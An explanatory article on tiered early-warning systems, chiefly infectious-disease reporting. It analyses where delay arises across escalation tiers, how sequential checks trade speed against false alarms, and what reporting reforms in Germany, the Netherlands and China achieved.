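# Tiered early-warning systems and how escalation layers affect the speed of response

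## What a tiered warning system does, and where the time goes

An early-warning system is a standing arrangement for detecting danger and alerting the people who can act on it. In a tiered system, a warning passes through several levels of authority, for example from a clinic to a county health office, then to a state department, then to a national agency or an international body. Governments run such systems for infectious disease, armed conflict, nuclear accidents, faulty products and cyberattacks, and some have begun to write similar rules for artificial intelligence.

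A tier is one level in such a chain, for example a public office or a committee inside a company. A signal is an observation that may point to danger but that no one has judged yet. It becomes an alert once a tier judges it serious enough to send to someone who can act. An alert that turns out to need no response is a false alarm. Escalation means passing a signal or an alert to the next tier up.

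Tiers are usually criticised for slowing the response, since each one takes some time, and defended for keeping the people at the top from responding to noise. Both claims are true of some systems. How far each holds depends mostly on who may act before the tiers above have finished, which is easy to miss on an organisation chart.

### From a bad meal to a national agency

*Timeline for Reporting Cases of Salmonella Infection*, a chart from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), shows the usual delays after someone eats chicken contaminated with Salmonella, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea and fever. The person falls ill after one to three days and sees a doctor one to five days later. Diagnosis takes another one to three days. Shipping the bacteria to a public health laboratory takes up to seven days, and the laboratory then needs two to ten days to establish their type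 and "DNA fingerprint", the genetic pattern that shows whether two patients caught the same strain. No one can confirm that the patient belongs to an outbreak until this work is done.

The steps take between 5 and 28 days in total. CDC gives two to four weeks as typical, and CDC's *Foodborne Outbreak Investigation Timeline* puts the usual lag at three to four weeks, so real cases fall nearer the slow end. At that end, 11 of the 28 days pass before anybody knows that the illness is Salmonella, and no public office has caused any of that delay. The other 17 days are spent on shipping and typing, which aren't needed to treat the patient but are needed to find out whether a case in Ohio and a case in Texas have the same source.

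Warnings can travel faster when the pattern is obvious on the spot. If twenty guests fall ill after the same dinner, one of them may call the health department, which can then inspect the kitchen without waiting for a laboratory to fingerprint the pathogen. CDC's *Acute Enteric Disease Outbreaks* also describes emergency physicians who call the department's epidemiologists because they are seeing more cases than they expect.

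### What the upper tiers are for

A single city or county health department investigates most foodborne outbreaks, according to *How Government Responds to Food Illness Outbreaks*, a guide for the American public. The state health department takes over when an outbreak spreads across several cities or counties, and it may ask CDC for help when the outbreak is large or the illness is severe or unusual. There are roughly four reasons to have agencies above the county level.

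Checking signals is the most familiar function of an escalation layer. Many signals are wrong, and a second office with a better laboratory can find that out before anyone closes a factory. Thai law, for example, requires health workers to report 13 dangerous diseases within three hours. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 suspected cases of MERS, a severe respiratory disease, and one of Lassa fever among the late reports of these diseases. Laboratory tests later ruled out all 20, so the delays did no harm, though nobody could have known that at the time.

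Tiers also combine scattered signals. One Salmonella case in each of ten counties looks ordinary to every county, and only an office that receives all ten reports can see a cluster. Higher tiers also have legal authority that local offices lack. A county health officer, for example, has no power over a food processor three states away. Finally, higher tiers can keep money, laboratories, vaccines and trained investigators in reserve, which a small office cannot do.

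There is some evidence that upper tiers make a response faster by providing resources. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, reviewed 41 outbreaks and other health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda with the officials who had handled them. The officials named 65 factors that had helped the response, and 29 of these were at the national level, including the quick release of money and supplies. They also named 56 factors that had held the response back, 19 of them national.

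### The delay as a sum

The time from the start of a danger to the decision to respond is a sum of smaller times:

T = D + R + (M₁ + W₁ + C₁) + … + (Mₙ + Wₙ + Cₙ) + A

- D is detection, the time until somebody notices.
- R is the time that person takes to decide to report.
- M₁ is the transmission of the report to the lowest tier, W₁ the wait until somebody there opens it, and C₁ the checking, up to the decision to pass it on. Each higher tier adds its own M, W and C.
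- A is the time the body with authority takes to decide to act.
- n is the number of tiers for which the response has to wait. It is often smaller than the number of tiers that exist.

The warning-response gap is the time between a warning reaching people who can act and their acting on it. It consists of the wait and the check at the acting tier, plus A. In bad cases, the people at that tier never act.

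For disease, measurements fairly consistently show that D is often the largest term and that the first report is often quick. Bochner and colleagues' study of 41 events used the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an event, one day to notify a public health authority, and seven days to complete a list of early response actions. The study found a median of 6 days to detect, 0 to notify and 8 to complete the early response. In 33 of the 41 events, the response began within a day of notification. However, the study counts notification as complete once the first authority with responsibility to act has been told, so the median of 0 doesn't measure delays in the tiers above it. The countries also chose which events to include, and officials reconstructed the dates afterwards.

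Thailand's figures cover far more events, 1,435 between January 2024 and June 2025, in a health system with five levels from subdistrict to nation. Regional staff recorded obstacles to detection in 530 events, to response in 259 and to notification in 227. The most common obstacle was patients putting off seeing a doctor, which redesigning the reporting chain would not fix. The tiers were often involved when notification went wrong, as poor coordination between public health offices made up 72 of the 234 obstacles recorded at that step. In one refugee camp, health officials learned late of a diarrhoea outbreak because aid workers had been using the wrong channel to reach the local health staff.

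The sum also explains why improvements to reporting can disappoint. *Timeliness of notification systems for infectious diseases* (Swaan, van den Broek and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 48 studies and divided the delay much as above, into the time taken by the patient, the doctor and the laboratory, and then the steps to the local, regional and national offices. Electronic reporting was faster than post, fax and telephone in 10 of the 13 studies that compared them, yet the faster systems still hardly ever met their deadlines. Software shortens M and perhaps W, but it doesn't shorten the delay when a doctor has not thought of measles. *Timeliness of infectious disease reporting, the Netherlands, 2003 to 2017* (Swaan, Wong and colleagues, 2019) concluded that a change in the law had cut the reporting delay and that the time taken to identify the disease was the next delay to reduce.

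A tier adds to the total response time only if the response has to wait for it. For example, CDC's *Multistate Foodborne Outbreaks* explains that in US Salmonella investigations, state and local health departments interview sick people about what they ate before the fingerprint results come back. The interviews and the laboratory work overlap, so only the longer of the two adds to the response time.

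Three designs for routing a report differ in this respect. In a hypothetical example, the local office needs a total of 10 hours to receive, open and check a report, the state office needs 20 and the national body needs 30.

Under sequential routing, each tier receives the signal only after the tier below has passed it on, so a national decision comes after 60 hours. But if the local office may close the kitchen on its own authority, the kitchen closes after 10 hours, and the other 50 hours delay only the national decision. Under parallel notification, the reporter tells all three offices at once, and the national body decides after 30 hours. A response that needs the consent of all three also takes 30 hours, because the slowest office takes that long. If any one of them may order the response, it takes 10 hours.

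In direct reporting, the reporter sends the signal straight to the top or to a shared database, without approval by the tiers between. The national decision again comes after 30 hours, but the local office, which usually makes the household visits, may not know about the signal unless it has access to the database. The 30-hour estimate is also optimistic, because the national body may take longer to check reports when nobody has looked at them beforehand and it receives every report in the country.

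### An inbox read once a day

W, the time a report waits before somebody opens it, is the easiest term in the sum to overlook because no one is working on the report during that time. If reports arrive at random times and an office reads its inbox once every 24 hours, a report waits between 0 and 24 hours, and 12 on average. In general, the average wait is half the interval between readings.

Weekends make the delay much longer. If an office opens its inbox at nine on working days only, a report that arrives just after nine on Friday goes unread for 72 hours, and the average wait over the week rises from 12 hours to about 22. Offices also miss their own schedules. Australian officials took about 35 hours in September 2026 to notice an emailed warning in an inbox they checked daily, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

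When several tiers each read their reports once a day, the total delay depends on how their reading times line up. Suppose three tiers all read at nine in the morning and forward what matters later the same day. A report waits 12 hours on average for the first reading and then exactly 24 for each of the next two, so the top tier opens it after an average of 60 hours. If the second tier reads at eleven and the third at one in the afternoon, the average falls to 16 hours without anyone working faster or any tier being removed, provided each office forwards within two hours. A duty officer with a telephone at every tier would cut the waits to almost nothing. For the most urgent dangers, that is probably the improvement with the fewest drawbacks, since it keeps all the checking in place.

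### What extra checks do to accuracy

The checks take time, but they also improve accuracy. The standard way to think about that benefit comes from the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares two extreme ways of organising decisions. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if every level approves it, and a higher level sees only what the lower one has approved. In a polyarchy, their word for decentralised authority, a proposal goes ahead as soon as any one unit approves it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extends the comparison to any number of levels and adds the committee, whose members all judge at the same time and need some minimum number of votes to approve a proposal.

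They wrote about firms choosing projects. In a warning system, a good project corresponds to a true signal, a bad project to a false one, and approval to passing the signal on. If each reader passes a given kind of signal with probability p, then n readers in sequence all pass it with probability pⁿ. If only one of the n readers needs to pass it, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the reader at each of three tiers independently passes 90% of true signals and 20% of false ones. If a signal must pass all three in sequence, 72.9% of true signals (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 0.8% of false ones (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get through. If any one reader can raise the alert, a true signal fails only when all three miss it (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%), so 99.9% get through. A false signal fails only when all three reject it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%), so 48.8% get through.

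How useful the alerts are then depends on how rare real danger is. Let one signal in a hundred be true, so that 10,000 signals contain 100 true ones:

| Design | True signals passed | False signals passed | Alerts per 10,000 signals | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tier | 90% | 20% | 2,070 | 4% |
| Three tiers, all must pass the signal | 72.9% | 0.8% | 152 | 48% |
| Three tiers, any one can raise the alert | 99.9% | 48.8% | 4,931 | 2% |
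| Three tiers, two of three must agree | 97.2% | 10.4% | 1,127 | 9% |

With the sequence, nearly half the alerts that reach responders are real, but 27 of the 100 true signals never reach them. The any-one rule misses almost no true signals, but responders face about 48 false alarms for each real danger. Moving from the sequence to the any-one rule adds 27 true signals and 4,752 false alarms, or 176 false alarms for each true signal gained. That could be worthwhile for a reactor accident, where the first response may be to wake a duty officer, but it would be a terrible choice if every alert led to the evacuation of a town.

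Sah and Stiglitz find that a hierarchy should have fewer levels when the mix of projects is better or when each one is more expensive to judge. The worked example illustrates the effect of a better mix. If one signal in five were true instead of one in a hundred, 53% of the alerts from a single tier would already be true, and the benefit of two more approvals would be much smaller than the harm from the dangers they caused the system to miss.

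Sah and Stiglitz assume that the loss from delay is proportional to the number of judgements made one after another, so in their analysis a hierarchy is the slowest of the three forms and a committee the fastest. In the example, a true signal that gets through the sequence always takes three readings. Under the any-one rule it takes 1.1 on average, if a second reader looks only at what the first has rejected. The committee needs one round.

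Removing tiers does not always save that time, because the lower tiers also reduce the number of signals the top tier has to read. The top tier reads only 477 of the 10,000 signals in the three-tier sequence, but all of them under direct reporting. At 15 minutes each, that is 2,500 hours of work instead of about 119. Unless the office hires enough readers to match, saving the hours spent on M₁, W₁ and C₁ leads to a longer wait at the top instead. The accurate sequence is also faster overall than its three readings suggest, because its responders are not busy with 48 false alarms for every real one. A designer can learn rather little from a figure for speed without one for false and missed alarms, or the other way round.

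### When the tiers make the same mistake

The arithmetic has a serious weakness. Multiplying 0.2 by itself three times is right only if the tiers err independently, so that a false signal that gets past the first reader is no more likely than any other to get past the second. In a real chain, the second reader often works from the first reader's summary, so the tiers above never see what it leaves out. All the tiers may also follow the same guideline about which symptoms count.

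Suppose the three tiers reach the same verdict on half of all signals and judge the other half independently. The sequence then passes 81.5% of true signals and 10.4% of false ones, and only 7% of alerts are true, compared with 48% if the tiers judged every signal independently. If they always reach the same verdict, three tiers are as accurate as one and take three times as long. Much of the value of an added tier therefore depends on whether it uses new information, such as a different laboratory test, other regions' data, or a telephone call to the original reporter.

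Readers may also change their behaviour because of their place in the system. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* treats this as one of two effects of an organisation's structure, along with how it combines individual errors. In their later article, the two economists mostly set the effect on behaviour aside and defended this choice. If each member of a committee has a single yes-or-no clue, and approves good projects at least half the time and bad ones at most half the time, then no member can improve the result by voting against the clue. They argue that hierarchies behave similarly under plausible conditions. The example's approval rates of 90% and 20% fall within these limits. But officials usually have more than a yes-or-no clue, and a nurse or junior analyst who knows that two more offices will check may well pass on anything doubtful. If the lower two tiers pass on everything, only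 the third tier's judgement counts, and it comes after all three delays.

The model also treats each signal in isolation, but many dangers produce repeated signals. An outbreak that the sequence misses this week will probably produce another patient next week. If signals arrive weekly and each has the same independent 72.9% chance of getting through, an outbreak needs an average of 1.37 signals before an alert goes out, so the misses add about two and a half days to the delay. Under the any-one rule they add almost nothing. If a danger gives only one signal before the harm, such as a single report of a cracked valve, the sequence has a 27% chance of missing it entirely.

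## Disease notification in Germany: delay measured at each tier

Germany's health offices pass reports of infectious disease from the local to the state to the national tier. The national database holds a date for most steps, so researchers can measure how long each tier kept a report. In 2013 a change in the law shortened the deadlines nationwide on the same day, which gives some idea of how deadlines affect delay. Germany sped up all three tiers, while China removed the middle tiers from the reporting route.

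### The route of a case report

*Timeliness in the German surveillance system for infectious diseases* (Schumacher, Diercke and colleagues, 2017) describes the route at the time of the reform. Doctors had to report 29 diseases, and laboratories any confirmed finding of 52 pathogens, usually by fax to the local health office. Staff there investigated the case, took measures against further infections and typed the details into a database. They also checked whether the case met the national case definition, the criteria for counting a patient as a case. If it did, the office sent an anonymous record electronically to the state agency, which sent it on to the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute. Computer programs search the data for outbreaks every day.

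The local office acts without waiting for the tiers above it, so those tiers don't delay the response to a single patient with measles. They matter when an outbreak crosses district boundaries, as in 2012, when investigators linked a norovirus outbreak in several states to frozen strawberries.

### From one week to one working day

The reform followed the 2011 outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. Before the outbreak, a report took a median of 7 days to get from the local office to the national institute. The amended Infection Protection Act, in force from 29 March 2013, gave local and state offices one working day to report a case instead of one week. It also made doctors and laboratories responsible for getting their notices to the local office within 24 hours. The offices needed no new software or staff, since sending a record takes only a few minutes.

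Schumacher and colleagues analysed 665,442 cases from 28 March 2012 to 28 March 2014, about a year on each side of the change, from 392 local offices and 16 state agencies. They left out rare diseases and four diseases, including mumps and whooping cough, that became notifiable only with the reform. Their main measure, local reporting time, runs from the date a doctor or laboratory sent the notice to the date the local office sent the case to the state. It covers the transmission, the wait until somebody opened the notice, and the checking (M₁ + W₁ + C₁ in the earlier sum). They could calculate it for 83% of cases. State reporting time runs from when the state agency received the record to when it sent the record to the national institute.

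The median local reporting time fell from 4 days before the reform to 1 day after it. The median state reporting time was 0 days (the same calendar day) both before and after, because the states were already forwarding cases daily. The state tier between the local offices and the national institute therefore added less than a day in a typical case, and nearly all the delay the reform could remove was at the local level.

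Much of the old four-day delay was probably waiting time. Even before the reform, the median time until the local office began its investigation was 0 days for notices sent between Monday and Thursday. An office that sends its finished cases to the state once a week holds each one for three and a half days on average, which is close to the old median. Many offices seem to have opened notices promptly and then held finished records for a weekly dispatch, as the law allowed. That would explain why a new deadline could work so quickly without extra staff.

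The reform did less for the slow cases, and a quarter of all cases still took 4 days or more. In a statistical model that adjusted for disease, weekday, software and the number of notices an office received, the average time fell to 54% of its earlier level, a smaller drop than in the median. Only 58% of cases left the local office within one working day, compared with 98% at the state agencies. Some of the other 42% were probably reported lawfully, because the duty to report begins only when a case meets the case definition, and the database does not record that date.

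The delay varies widely by disease. After the reform, the median delay was 1 day for norovirus, salmonella and measles, 4 days for hepatitis B and C, and 7 days for tuberculosis, and a quarter of tuberculosis cases took 18 days or more. For hepatitis B, an office may need a long time to collect the information that shows whether a patient meets the case definition. In some offices, tuberculosis specialists handle the reports instead of the usual notification staff.

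Delays also varied a lot between local offices. The median fell from 7 days to 3 in the slowest quarter of offices and from 2 days to 1 in the fastest quarter. Notices sent on a Friday took a median of 3 days, compared with 1 day for Monday. Offices with more notices per day were slightly faster, perhaps because they had a daily routine for handling them. After adjustment, cases from one commercial software product took about 80% longer than cases from the national institute's own program, and the researchers couldn't say why.

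Schumacher and colleagues found no sign that faster reporting had made the offices' data worse. The share of records with a date of first symptoms stayed at 79%. Offices sent each case an average of 1.62 times before the reform and 1.68 times afterwards, as they corrected it or added details. These measures of accuracy are indirect. They don't show how many records later turned out to be wrong, so the study can't show whether the shorter deadline produced more false alarms.

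### What the comparison cannot prove

The new deadline applied to every office in Germany at once, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. The evidence that the law reduced delays is still fairly good. Delays fell shortly after the change and for every disease, and the comparison covers two full years, so the seasons can't explain the fall.

But other things were changing too. The 2011 outbreak had already drawn attention to slow reporting, and most of the fall in the average time before an office began work on a notice came in the year before the law took effect. The reform also combined a rule for the offices with one for doctors and laboratories. Either could have shortened local reporting time, which includes the time a notice takes to reach the office. The study measured how fast records moved, not whether anyone found an outbreak sooner or prevented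 a case.

A similar reform in the Netherlands gives a better comparison because it shortened the deadline for some diseases and not others. From December 2008, Dutch local offices had 3 days instead of 7 to report hepatitis A, Q fever and psittacosis (an infection caught from birds) to the national institute, and 7 days instead of a month for whooping cough and malaria. Swaan and colleagues found that in the four years after the change, the median reporting delay fell from 1 day to 0 for all of these except hepatitis A, which was already at 0. The electronic system linking local offices to the institute had been in place since 2003, so new software doesn't explain the fall.

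However, the median also fell from 1 day to 0 for hepatitis B and leptospirosis, which had no new deadline. Part of the effect may therefore have come from the attention a new law brings. The Dutch researchers suspect that renewed monitoring of delays contributed. A government that copied the deadline without following up on late reports might get a smaller improvement.

### Which link is usually slowest

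The German figures measure delay only from when someone sends a notice. The 2018 review by Swaan and colleagues covers more of the chain, from the patient to the national office. The reviewers called a link timely if at least 80% of reports met the study's deadline. Of the 39 studies with a deadline, 11 met this standard, 12 had fewer than half of their reports on time, and the rest fell in between or had mixed results. Laboratories did better than doctors. In 5 of the 10 studies that followed doctors' reports alone, most reports were late.

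Only 5 of the 48 studies focused on the links above the local office, so there is much less evidence about the higher tiers than about the first report. The reviewers nevertheless conclude that the patient, the doctor and the laboratory take longer than all the reporting steps. Their measures for these early stages run until the notice reaches the local office, so they include some reporting time and exaggerate the difference.

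The Dutch study avoids this problem. Between 2013 and 2017, the median time from first symptoms to laboratory confirmation was 23 days, and the median times from confirmation to the local office and from there to the national institute were both 0 days. Whooping cough, with a median of 33 days to confirmation, made up 63% of the cases. If every disease counts equally, the average delays for the three steps are 13.2, 0.4 and 0.1 days, which rank in the same order.

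Upper tiers were slower in South Korea. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2009), in *Timeliness of national notifiable diseases surveillance system in Korea*, followed six diseases through the country's three tiers from 2001 to 2006. For shigellosis, a bacterial infection of the gut, doctors reported 85% of cases within a day. Local offices then passed on only 64% within a day and provinces 65%, so 53% of cases reached the national agency within the three days allowed in total. Still, the median time from symptoms to diagnosis was 5 days, more than half of the 9 days a report took to reach the national agency.

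Delays varied much more in the United States. Jajosky and Groseclose (2004), in *Evaluation of reporting timeliness of public health surveillance systems for infectious diseases*, studied reports from 1999 to 2001. For meningococcal disease, a bacterial infection that can kill within days, the median time from a laboratory result to the national record was 2 days in one state and 117 in another. CDC recommended that states report suspected cases as soon as they learned of them, but some states reported only confirmed ones. In those states, waiting for confirmation was part of the delay, and nobody at the national level could see a case until it was confirmed.

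Dutch records of the same disease give some reasons for late reports. Brandwagt, van der Ende and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of the surveillance system for invasive meningococcal disease*, found that 86% of notices between 2004 and 2016 reached the regional office within one working day. Staff had noted a possible reason for 65 of the 254 late notices. In 23 cases the hospital had forgotten to notify, in 16 there were late test results or human or technical errors, in 12 the tests had at first been negative, and in 9 staff were unsure whether the symptoms met the criteria.

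The Dutch system also has a second route that can catch forgotten cases. Laboratories send bacterial samples to a national reference laboratory, which reports its findings directly to the national institute. In 28 cases, the local laboratory notified the regional office only after the national institute had contacted that office. A second route can be more useful than another level of approval, because an approver sees only cases already reported.

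### What electronic reporting changed

Electronic reporting was faster than older methods in most of the comparisons in the 2018 review. Most gains were between 0 and 11 days, but two studies found gains of months. In three comparisons, the older methods were as fast or faster. Some of the largest time savings came from using phones in places that relied on paper. In South Africa, text messages cut the median time for malaria reporting and follow-up from 37 days to 7, and in Papua New Guinea the average fell from 84 days to 2.4.

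In 2013, Germany already had electronic links above the local office, but the first link, into the local office, still used fax until 2020. *Digitalization of the Mandatory Notifications System for Infectious Diseases in Germany* (Suwono, Rode and colleagues, 2026) describes DEMIS, the national electronic system that replaced the fax. By August 2025, all 376 local offices could receive notices through DEMIS, and it had carried about 53.5 million laboratory notices, 50.5 million of them for the virus that causes COVID-19.

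Some manual work remains. Local software can import a notice automatically only if the laboratory used the right standard codes, and in August 2025 just 62% of laboratory notices had a suitable code for the type of sample. Staff have to enter by hand whatever the software can't read. Specialist laboratories also still send species identifications and genome sequences on paper, according to anecdotal reports. This matters because these results can link patients in different districts to one source. Suwono and colleagues did not measure whether notices now arrive sooner.

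### When a faster report prevents further cases

Reporting a case a day sooner helps more for some diseases than for others. Bonačić Marinović, Swaan and colleagues (2015) modelled this for six infections with Dutch data in *Quantifying Reporting Timeliness to Improve Outbreak Control*. The model assumes that as soon as a local office hears of a patient, it finds everyone the patient has infected and stops all of them from infecting others. Real offices are slower, so the results are an upper limit on what fast reporting can achieve.

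For measles, the model uses a reproduction number (R) of 8, meaning that each patient would infect 8 others on average if nobody intervened. An outbreak shrinks only if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. With Dutch reporting delays, a measles patient has already caused 95% of the infections he or she will cause by the time the local office hears of the case, so isolating that patient alone prevents very few infections. The people the patient infected have caused only 42% of theirs, so tracing them can still prevent the other 58%.

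The model has two conditions for control, where P is the share of infections that these contacts have already caused when the report arrives:

- Under the lenient condition, R × P must be below 1. This assumes that the report prevents as large a share of the first patient's infections as of the contacts'.
- Under the strict condition, R² × P must be below 1. This assumes that the report comes too late to prevent any of the first patient's infections.

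The true condition lies between the two. For measles, R × P is 8 × 0.42, or about 3.4, so the outbreak grows even under the lenient condition. P would have to fall below 12.5% to bring R × P below 1.

The table gives the median delay from first symptoms to the report at the local office and the longest median delay that would allow control. The later Dutch medians come from Swaan and colleagues, and the other figures come from Bonačić Marinović and colleagues.

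| Disease | Median delay, 2003–2011 (days) | Median delay, 2013–2017 (days) | Longest delay, lenient condition (days) | Longest delay, strict condition (days) | Fall in P from one day saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis A | 8.6 | 7 | 17 | 8 | 9.7% |
| Hepatitis B | 14.7 | 12 | 42 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Measles | 9.0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 12.6% |
| Mumps | 9.0 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 13.5% |
| Whooping cough | 40.8 | 34 | 4.5 | Not possible | 0.7% |
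| Shigellosis | 14.6 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 2.4% |

Reporting measles or mumps a few days sooner can decide whether contact tracing controls an outbreak. Hepatitis B spreads so slowly that reports already arrive in time under the lenient condition, so another day makes little difference. For whooping cough and shigellosis, the contacts have already caused more than 80% of their infections by the time the report arrives, and a whooping cough report sent a week earlier could still come weeks too late.

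Fast reporting also can't make up for unreported cases. In the model, measles can't be controlled if more than 12% of cases go unreported, even when the rest are reported on the day symptoms begin. By one estimate, only about 9% of cases were reported during the Dutch measles outbreak of 2013–2014, mainly because most patients never saw a doctor.

The model counts delay only until the local office hears of a case, and most of the time saved by the German reform came after that point. The model therefore gives no reason to expect that the reform prevented many infections among a patient's direct contacts. Its benefit would have to come in outbreaks spread over several districts, which neither study measured.

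### The 7-1-7 target

Reporting deadlines cover only part of the chain. The 7-1-7 target, introduced in section 1, is an attempt to set time limits for all of it, from detection to the early response. Frieden and colleagues at Resolve to Save Lives, a global health organisation, proposed the target in July 2021, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*, a study of South Sudan. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, a study of Cambodia, explains that the early response consists of seven actions, including an initial investigation and an epidemiological analysis.

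*Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, which applied the target at a Ugandan border crossing, explains how the date of emergence depends on the disease. For a disease that is always present, it is the date when cases rise above the usual level by a set amount. For a disease new to the area, it is the date of the first known patient's first symptoms. Detection may therefore look faster for a disease that is always present, because the delay is not measured from the early cases that blend into the background.

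Most events in the five-country study by Bochner and colleagues missed at least one of the three limits. Early response was the only step whose median time exceeded its limit, and obstacles were most common below the national level, including in clinics and hospitals. In Thailand, events missed the notification limit most often. Watakulsin and colleagues report that 85% of events met the limit for detection, 73% for notification and 83% for response, and that half met all three. Most of the late notifications were probably not very late. The limit was one day, the median notification time was 0 days, and three quarters of notifications took 2 days or less.

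Thailand's figures for its most dangerous diseases are quite different. Officials notified 95% of these events on time and responded on time to 99%, but they detected only 71% within the limit. These diseases have a three-hour legal deadline for notification, but staff probably also take them more seriously, so the deadline may not be the only reason for the prompt reports. Neither the deadline nor extra attention could speed up a report before somebody had recognised the disease.

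Comparisons between countries need some care, because evaluators do not always measure notification time to the same tier. Bochner and colleagues measured it to the first responsible authority, while the Ugandan evaluation timed the district's report to the national health ministry. By the first method, a German case would count as notified when the fax reached the local office, so the shorter 2013 deadlines for passing it to higher tiers would not have changed the score.

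## China's direct reporting network, from SARS to Wuhan

After SARS, a severe form of pneumonia, spread from China in 2003, the Chinese government went further than shortening deadlines and let hospitals enter each case in a national database that every tier can read. This very large direct reporting system seems to work well for familiar diseases. Yet when a new coronavirus was spreading in Wuhan in December 2019, the head of the national disease agency learned of the outbreak from social media.

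### Monthly totals by post

Before 2004, the national government received monthly totals, not individual case reports. According to *Surveillance systems for neglected tropical diseases*, hospitals posted the month's number of cases to the county health department, which reported the sum to the prefecture, the tier between county and province. The prefecture reported to the province, and the province to the central government. Until the mid-1980s, the figures took 30 to 40 days to reach the Ministry of Health, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. Some areas then began to use computers, but the data still had to pass through every level until the end of 2003.

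Faster mail would have removed only part of this delay, because a patient diagnosed on the second of the month was not counted until the month ended. The totals also hid the patterns that outbreak investigators look for. If a county reported 40 typhoid cases, officials above the county level could not tell whether the cases were unrelated or all came from one contaminated well.

### One entry that every tier can read

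The new network opened on 1 January 2004. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe how it works in *China Information System for Disease Control and Prevention*. Hospital staff enter each case through a website, and the record goes straight to the data centre of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), the national technical agency for infectious disease. Staff in the county, the prefecture, the province and Beijing can then see as much of it as their clearance allows. Local and provincial offices still check the data, as *Epidemiology of Imported Infectious Diseases, China, 2005–2016* notes, but the national office already has the record by then.

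According to *Epidemiological features and trends in the mortality rates*, the law required hospitals to report plague, cholera, SARS and pulmonary anthrax within two hours of diagnosis, and the other notifiable diseases within 24 hours.

The best-known figures for the time saved come from *Network strengthens war against disease* (2005), a short news item in a health-care journal. Wang Longde, then a vice-minister of health, told a symposium in Beijing that a local hospital's report had taken at least 24 days to reach China CDC before the network, and that any suspicious case could now reach it within one day. The 24-day figure is plausible, since it is in line with the 30 to 40 days of the postal era and with a system that counted cases once a month. The one-day figure is weaker because Wang was describing what the network made possible rather than a measured average, the item gives no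 sample or method, and he was the official responsible for the project. He and his colleagues later claimed a tenfold increase in reporting speed, which would reduce 24 days to more than two.

Direct reporting almost certainly saved weeks, though nobody can say exactly how many. The saving depended on hospitals and clinics being connected to the network. At the end of 2004, more than 57% of township hospitals had no link to it. Two years later, 29% of township hospitals and clinics still had to telephone their cases to another institution with internet access, which added a step to the reporting of rural cases.

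### Alerts that go back down to the county

A database that receives every case in China gives the top tier more reports than it can read, the problem described in the first section. To address this, China CDC introduced the China Infectious Disease Automated-alert and Response System in 2008. The software searches the database for unusual numbers and sends the results to the lowest tier for checking.

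According to *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems*, the software uses different methods for rare and common diseases. For severe diseases with few cases, it monitors reports in real time and raises an alert when their number reaches a fixed threshold. For common diseases, it runs a statistical test once a day.

*Hand, foot and mouth disease in China* (Li, Lai and colleagues) describes a daily test for outbreaks of a common childhood infection that occasionally kills. A program compares each county's cases that day with the average for a seven-day period that ended three days earlier. The gap presumably keeps the early days of an outbreak from raising the average. The program also accounts for how much the county's numbers usually vary, so a jump that would be unremarkable in one county can trigger an alert in another with steadier figures. An alert goes out when the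 resulting score exceeds 1.3, a threshold the designers chose as a compromise between missed outbreaks and false alarms.

The alert goes by text message to designated staff at the county disease control centre. They review the cases, call the clinics that reported them and, if the threat looks real, visit the site. They then record what they did on two web forms. Epidemiologists at higher levels can read these straight away but do not have to approve the check.

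*Performance of china infectious disease automated-alert and response system in 2014* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues) reports 386,578 alerts for 33 diseases that year. County staff responded to 99.24% of them. The median response time was 1.0 hour, and a quarter of responses took 3.8 hours or more. These times probably cover only the desk check, since a field visit and laboratory tests would take longer.

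Accuracy depended heavily on the detection method. The fixed thresholds produced 163,649 alerts, and staff confirmed the disease in about half of them. The statistical tests produced 222,929 alerts, of which only 3,159 (1.42%) were suspected outbreaks. That is a lower share than in the first section's example where any single tier could raise the alert.

Checking these false alarms takes each county little time, but the hours add up nationally. Counties received an average of 1.48 statistical alerts a week. If each check took half an hour, a county would spend about 38 hours a year on them, and the whole country more than 110,000. That may be a reasonable use of time to get alerts checked within hours, particularly as a county officer can often dismiss one by looking at the records. The more serious danger is that people who have dismissed 70 alerts in a row stop looking closely at the next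 one, and the 99% response rate doesn't measure how carefully they check.

Even a fairly accurate test gives many false alarms when it runs every day in every county. For hand, foot and mouth disease, Li and colleagues found that the system detected 92.7% of outbreaks and correctly raised no alert 95.0% of the time when there was no outbreak. If the second figure refers to single days in single counties, the remaining 5% would produce about five false alarms per county every 100 days. The system raised 5.6 alerts in total per county over the same period.

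It also isn't clear how much the alerts shortened outbreaks. The software detected outbreaks an average of 2.1 days after the first case entered the database. After the disease joined the alert system in May 2010, the average outbreak shrank from 19.4 cases to 15.8, and the time from its start to the official report fell from 10.0 days to 9.1. There was no comparison group, and the disease had only become notifiable in 2008, so growing experience among local staff may explain part of the improvement. Most of the remaining nine days passed either before a doctor reported the first child or while staff confirmed the outbreak.

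### A disease that was not on the list

The alert software counts cases of diseases that doctors have already named. *Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19* points out that Chinese surveillance relied on confirmed cases, and that ordinary health units can't run laboratory tests to confirm a new disease.

China had direct reporting for known diseases but another route for unknown ones. According to *Status and Challenges of Public Health Emergency Management in China*, hospitals had to report serious diseases and diseases of unknown cause within two hours, by telephone or fax, to agencies that the health authorities had designated. *COVID-19 and healthcare system in China* describes how such a report then went up one level at a time, from the county centre to the prefecture, the province and finally China CDC, with each level analysing it.

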